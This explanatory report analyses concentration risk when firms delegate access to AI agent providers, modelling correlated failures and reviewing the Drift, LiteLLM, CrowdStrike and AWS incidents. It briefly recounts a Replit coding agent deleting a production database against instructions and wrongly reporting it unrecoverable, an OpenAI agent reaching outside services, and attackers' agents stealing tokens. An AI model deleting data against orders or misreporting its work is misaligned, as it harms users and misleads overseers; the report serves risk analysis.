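A firm could keep the second vendor's permissions switched off until it needs them. If they were active 1% of the time and the risk of misuse were proportional to that time, the chance of misuse would be about 2.02%, barely more than with one vendor. The usual advice about backups encourages firms to leave the permissions on. Ticong, for example, recommends testing whether employees can complete a task through the backup without requesting new access, and the easiest way to pass that test is to give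 the backup vendor standing permissions. It would be better for the firm's own system to activate prepared permissions automatically when the main vendor fails.

Notebookcheck (2026) suggests a model on the user's own hardware as a backup. A local model would not depend on a shared data centre or be affected by a rush of other customers, but it would be less capable than the large cloud models and would need the same care with permissions.

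The access-weighted HHI is the right measure for misuse, but for outages, each agent's share should be weighted by how much losing it would cost. Losing an agent that answers thousands of routine customer questions may be costly even if its permissions are harmless. An agent that pays suppliers once a month can be out for a day without anyone noticing, but misuse of its access could empty an account. The value of *p* also differs, since brief outages happen many times a year.

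### Are large providers safer?

The model so far uses the same probability of failure, *p*, for every provider. Defenders of concentration can argue that large providers are less likely to fail because they employ better security teams, find flaws sooner and can afford spare capacity. If so, moving access from small providers to large ones lowers *p* while raising the HHI.

Suppose a provider with 10% of access has a 2% chance of failing, and each doubling of a provider's share multiplies that chance by a constant factor. The next table applies this to the market with shares of 50%, 30% and 20%. For comparison, with ten equal providers, the share of access affected averages 2%, with a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points, and there is a 0.09% chance that at least 30% of access is affected.

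| Doubling a provider's share multiplies its risk by | Average access affected | Standard deviation | Chance that at least 30% is affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.41 | 3.8% | 12.2 points | 7.8% |
| 1 | 2.0% | 8.6 | 4.0% |
| 0.71 | 1.1% | 6.2 | 2.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.6% | 4.5 | 1.1% |
| 0.125 | 0.08% | 1.4 | 0.09% |

If risk falls at all as providers get larger, the average falls too. But risk has to halve each time a provider's size doubles to bring the standard deviation back to about where it was with ten providers. Each provider contributes roughly *sᵢ*²*pᵢ* to the variance. If *pᵢ* is proportional to 1/*sᵢ*, that contribution is proportional to *sᵢ*, and the sum no longer depends on how the market is divided.

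Halving the risk still leaves very large failures about 12 times as likely as with ten providers. To offset concentration for these failures too, each doubling would have to cut the risk to an eighth. On these numbers, better security at large providers can easily justify concentration to someone concerned with average losses, but only extraordinarily good security would justify it to someone concerned with disasters.

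Attackers may also undo the advantage by targeting larger providers more often. The yearly risk of a break-in is roughly the number of serious attempts multiplied by the chance that each succeeds. If doubling a provider's size halves the success rate but also doubles the number of attempts, its risk doesn't change, as in the table's second row. If each doubling nearly triples the attempts, the largest provider becomes the most likely to fail, as in the top row.

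Breaking into a provider with half the market's access yields five times as much as breaking into one with a tenth, so the larger provider is the better target for a thief unless it is also five times as hard to break into. Nobody chooses where an accident such as a faulty update happens, so the case for large providers is stronger for accidental failures than for attacks.

There is little evidence on how an AI company's size affects risk. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, attack success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google is a much larger company than Anthropic, but Anthropic had a larger share of business API spending, so this 17-fold difference doesn't show whether size helps. More capable models were only slightly more resistant. The attackers also had more information than they usually would, and both companies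 have since released newer models.

A provider's rapid growth may matter more for outages than its size. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* describes how Ookla, a network-testing company, analyzed user complaints about four major AI apps. Ookla counted 51 days of high disruption across the apps in the first quarter of 2026, up from six a year earlier. Of the 51, 39 were at Claude, whose share of business customers was rising quickly. Ookla counted a day if complaints about an app exceeded ten times that app's median, so the threshold was much higher for apps that normally receive many complaints.

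Large providers can also limit a failure's reach by dividing their customers' access into compartments, each with its own credentials. If each of the three providers had ten equal compartments that failed independently, the standard deviation would fall from 8.6 points to 2.7, lower than with ten undivided providers. Compartments at the same provider share staff and code, so they won't be fully independent. With a correlation of 0.3 between them, the standard deviation would be 5.2 points. A flawed model update would still affect every compartment unless the provider released it to a few of them first.

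## What past failures of shared software and access show

The formulas for correlated failure assume that a provider's failure affects all the access running through it. Four large failures between 2024 and 2026 help test that assumption.

| Event | What the shared product could access | Reported scale | How fast it spread | What stopped it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift, August 2025 | Customer databases, some mailboxes | Over 700 organisations potentially affected | 10 days | Cancelling every token | Unknown |
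| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Any credentials on the machine | 47,000 to 119,000 downloads | 40 minutes to 2.5 hours | Registry blocked the files | Unknown |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | The core of Windows | 8.5 million machines | 78 minutes | Withdrawal, then repairs by hand | $5.4 billion at large US firms |
| AWS, October 2025 | Databases and servers run from Virginia | About 70,000 organisations | At once, lasting over 14 hours | Repairs by AWS | $500–650 million at US firms |

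### Stolen Drift tokens

Drift is an AI chat agent that talks to visitors on a company's website. Its customers connected it to Salesforce, where they keep their sales records, and some also connected email and other applications. Salesloft, which owned Drift, stored the resulting OAuth tokens in its own AWS account. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) points out that most customers probably thought of Drift as one more approved Salesforce app. But an attacker who broke into Salesloft could use the tokens to get into those customers' databases.

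The attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025. From there they got into Drift's AWS environment and took the tokens, according to the company's findings in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's report on the thefts, describes how the attackers exported large amounts of Salesforce data between 8 and 18 August, then searched it for passwords and cloud keys that would give them access to further systems. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's tokens on 20 August. On 28 August, Google advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift as compromised, including those for other applications.

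Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of over 700 potentially impacted organisations, and The Hacker News reported that 22 companies had confirmed an impact by September. The number that lost data could be anywhere in between, because some of the 700 may have lost nothing and others had no reason to announce a loss. SC Media's *ShinyHunters group exploits OAuth trust, prompting Microsoft security upgrades* (2026) reports up to 700 victims, but for a year-long campaign that also included break-ins at two other companies, Gainsight and Klue, so that figure can't be added to Google's.

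The break-in at Klue, which sells companies information about their competitors, followed the same pattern. *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* (Millward, 2026) reports that Klue noticed the break-in on 12 June 2026 and that the attackers had accessed customers' data in Salesforce and other sales platforms. At least five of the affected customers were cybersecurity firms, according to *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms* (Poireault, 2026).

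### The LiteLLM library

LiteLLM is a free library that lets a program use many companies' AI models through one interface. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two altered versions of it to PyPI, the main public registry of Python software. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) explains that these versions searched the machine for cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to the attackers.

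Accounts of the scale differ. LiteLLM says the files were available for about 40 minutes. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* counted 46,996 downloads over 46 minutes in the registry's public logs. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI runs the registry, so its figures deserve more weight, but nobody seems to have reconciled them with the others. The download counts don't show how many organisations downloaded the files, because an automated system may download the same library many times a day.

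The security company CloudSEK reported that more than 2,500 companies were exposed, and news coverage widely repeated that number. CloudSEK reconstructed it from files the attackers had captured, and cautions that it doesn't prove a successful break-in at every company listed. Volkswagen's entry, for instance, has 2,242 runs of its build systems and no exposed secrets. CloudSEK also mentions 434,000 potentially exposed pipelines, the automated systems that build and test software, but The Hacker News (2026) established that this number counts captured files and theft events, not separate pipelines.

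Most of this exposure came from earlier stages of the attack rather than from LiteLLM. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), an analysis by another security company, covers 2,188 of the organisations. For 95% of them, the attackers were already collecting files before the altered LiteLLM versions appeared. They had first altered Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM and many other projects ran while building their software. Only 103 organisations first appear in the data on 24 March, although LiteLLM could also have exposed some of the others a second time.

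Damage is confirmed in a few cases. The Hacker News lists the security company Checkmarx, whose GitHub repositories the attackers entered, and the AI company Mercor among the victims. The European Union's computer emergency team traced the theft of about 91.7 GB of compressed data from a European Commission cloud account to Trivy. PyPI could block the altered files but not cancel the stolen credentials. TechRadar reports that the researcher Kevin Beaumont found some of the keys still working nearly five months later.

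The same group kept using credentials stolen from one project to get into the next. SOCRadar traces the chain to late February, when an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw took a Trivy access token. Trivy's owner, Aqua Security, replaced its credentials but left some access open, which the group used three weeks later. A correlation near 0 is probably too low for break-ins at companies that build their software with the same tools, though it may suit break-ins at unrelated companies.

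### CrowdStrike's update

CrowdStrike's security software runs in the core of Windows, where a fault can crash the whole machine. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent out a faulty file of threat-detection settings. It withdrew the file 78 minutes later, but crashed machines often couldn't download the correction, so technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Microsoft estimated that the file affected 8.5 million machines. CrowdStrike said about 99% of its Windows installations were back online by 29 July.

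Some CrowdStrike customers had chosen to run an older version of its software in case a new one was faulty. According to the company's review of the incident, this choice didn't apply to settings files, which went to everyone at once. CrowdStrike then committed to releasing these files in stages and letting customers control when they arrive.

### The AWS outage

Late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, two automated processes at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, interfered with each other and erased the network address of a database service in Virginia. Many other AWS services depend on that database. AWS restored the address in under three hours, but customers had trouble starting new servers until the following afternoon. The outage also took down the AI search company Perplexity, although nothing was wrong with its models.

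An outage at the network company Cloudflare on 18 November 2025 interrupted both ChatGPT and Claude. A firm that paid for both so that it had a backup might have lost access to both that morning.

### Incidents that involve agents more directly

In 2026, attackers also used AI agents in large break-ins. *AI Agents Breached 11 Organizations in 26 Seconds* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that agents exploited flaws in PaperCut, a print-management product, to compromise 395 organisations. The victims had given those agents no access, so the case doesn't test the risks of delegated access, but it does show how quickly an attacker can now exploit a shared weakness. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens 12 days after the first known theft, long after an attack at that speed would have ended.

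*AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, November 2026) reported break-ins at three companies that supply other software firms, and described hackers stealing access tokens for AI services.

The best-known mistakes by agents have mostly harmed one customer at a time. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a production database belonging to Jason Lemkin, who runs the software-business community SaaStr, although he had told it to make no changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent reported that the data couldn't be restored, but Lemkin restored it.

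Such an accident can be disastrous for the firm that suffers it, but it adds little to the risk of a very large failure. If a million firms each had an independent 2% chance of losing a database in a year, about 20,000 would lose one. The standard deviation would be only 140, so an insurer could plan for the total.

The same kind of accident could happen to many customers at once if it had a shared cause. After the deletion, Replit said it would automatically separate customers' test databases from their live ones. Many customers had therefore been working without that protection, and a model update that made the agent more likely to delete data could have harmed a large number of them in the same week.

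### Why many customers escaped

None of these events affected everyone who used the product, but the share depends heavily on the comparison.

| Event | Affected | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Over 700 organisations, potentially | More than 5,000 customers, Drift's own count in 2021 | About 14% |
| LiteLLM | 119,000 downloads | All LiteLLM downloads during the attack | 40–50% |
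| LiteLLM | 119,000 downloads | 15–20 million in a typical week | 0.6–0.8% |
| CrowdStrike | 8.5 million machines | All Windows machines | Under 1% |
| AWS | About 70,000 organisations | Customers in the millions | A few percent at most |

The CrowdStrike figure is the least useful for estimating reach within one provider, because most Windows machines never ran CrowdStrike's software. Probably close to 100% of the machines that had a recent version and were online during those 78 minutes received the faulty file.

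Permissions protected some customers. Larsen and colleagues found that the Drift attackers could read only the Google mailboxes that a company had specifically connected to Drift. They opened a "very small number" of these. Customers could also restrict how a stolen token could be used. Okta found that someone had tried to use a Drift token to access its Salesforce account but failed because the account accepted connections only from approved network addresses.

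A program's exposure to the two altered versions of LiteLLM depended heavily on which version it requested. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depend on LiteLLM, and 88% of them allowed the altered versions. But PyPI estimated that only 40% to 50% of actual installations were set to fetch the newest version. LiteLLM's official ready-made image specifies exact versions, so people who used it were safe. One of the altered versions, which made up 31% of the downloads FutureSearch counted, did nothing unless a program loaded a particular component.

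Timing mattered in all four events. Computers that were switched off while CrowdStrike's faulty file was available never received it. At AWS, servers that were already running kept working, so the outage mainly hurt customers who needed the database or had to start new servers. PyPI now advises developers to wait a few days before installing new releases, and developers who did so would have avoided both altered versions of LiteLLM. This advice is harder to follow with agents, because a firm usually can't keep an old copy of an agent product that its maker hosts and updates, the way a developer can keep an old copy of a library.

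The attackers' limited capacity probably spared some Drift customers. All the stored tokens may have been exposed, but the attackers still had to query each database, download the contents and search them for anything useful. Agents can do that work much faster than people, so future attackers may use a larger share of the access they steal. The 14% figure for Drift, even if accurate, is therefore a poor guide to future token thefts.

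### Correcting the reach of a failure

To allow for customers who escape, a forecaster can multiply a provider's share of all access by *q*, the fraction of that provider's access that the failure affects:

reach = *sᵢ* × *q*

If a provider carries half of all access and *q* is 14%, its failure affects 7% of the total instead of 50%.

An average *q* would understate the danger, however, because *q* varies so much between failures. A theft may affect a small part of a provider's customers, while a faulty update sent to everyone at once can affect nearly all of them. The next table uses the earlier market, with shares of 50%, 30% and 20% and a 2% yearly chance of failure at each provider, and illustrative values of *q*.

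| Value of *q* | Average access affected in a year | Standard deviation | Chance that at least 30% is affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 100% | 2.0% | 8.6 points | 4.0% |
| Always 14.5% | 0.29% | 1.3 | None |
| 5% in nine failures out of ten, 100% in the tenth | 0.29% | 2.8 | 0.4% |

The last two rows have the same average, but only the last one allows a disaster, and it fits the recorded events better. Compared with the original assumption, it cuts the average by a factor of about seven and the chance of a very large failure by a factor of ten. Concentration still matters in the same way, because a failure with a *q* of 100% at a large provider produces the worst years.

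Four events can't establish how often *q* is high. They are well documented because they were large, and a failure that affected 1% of a provider's customers might never make the news, so the typical *q* could be lower than in any of them. The events also can't give an estimate of *p*, the yearly chance of failure, because that requires counting the similar providers that had no serious failure in the same years.

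None of the four began with an error in a model's judgment. The thefts would have worked much the same way if Drift had contained no AI. *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes the closest recent case, in which an OpenAI agent accessed five outside services in July 2026, including the AI-sharing site Hugging Face. That case involved one agent reaching several organisations, whereas a flawed model update could make thousands of customers' agents go wrong at once. To predict that kind of failure, forecasters have to rely on tests of how often models err together.

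### What insurers expect widespread failures to cost

Parametrix and CyberCube, which model cyber risk for insurers, published estimates soon after the CrowdStrike and AWS failures. Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, has worked with outside modellers on much worse hypothetical events. In 2018 it published a study with AIR Worldwide on a cloud outage, and in 2023 it published one with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies on a payment-system attack.

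| Event or scenario | Estimated loss | What the estimate covers |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike (Parametrix) | $5.4 billion | Direct losses at Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft |
| CrowdStrike (CyberCube) | $400 million to $1.5 billion | Insured losses worldwide |
| AWS outage (Parametrix) | $500–650 million | Direct losses at US companies |
| AWS outage (CyberCube) | $38–581 million | Insured losses |
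| A leading cloud provider down for 3–6 days in the US (Lloyd's) | $6.9–14.7 billion | Direct losses, insured or not |
| Cyberattack on a major payment system (Lloyd's) | $2.2–16 trillion | Lost world output over five years |

The amounts can't be compared directly. The payment scenario counts the effects on economic growth in many countries, while Parametrix's CrowdStrike figure leaves out small firms and most companies outside the United States. CyberCube's highest estimate for the AWS outage is 15 times its lowest, partly because insurers didn't yet know which customers would claim.

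Industry averages also hide large differences between firms. Parametrix put the average loss at a Fortune 500 airline in the CrowdStrike failure at about $143 million. Delta Air Lines reported $380 million in lost revenue and $170 million in additional costs. Its total was nearly four times the average because it struggled for days to match crews with flights. A forecaster who knew only that six airlines ran the same security software would have missed most of Delta's loss.

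Parametrix expected insurers to pay for only 10% to 20% of the $5.4 billion in losses. Cyber policies commonly cover lost business only after a waiting period, often eight to twelve hours, and many firms recover before it ends.

These estimates mostly cover the cost of downtime, based on which companies depend on a supplier and how much they lose while it is unavailable. This method works reasonably well for an outage at an AI provider but poorly for misuse, which can do harm while every system stays online. Losses from misuse would depend on what the agents were allowed to do, which a list of each provider's customers doesn't show.

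The modellers also had no reason to include the cost of finding out what happened. After the CrowdStrike failure, a crashed machine was easy to recognise. If a widely used agent product had been misused for a week, each customer would have to work out which payments, messages and changes to its data were genuine. Many firms lack the records they would need to do this.
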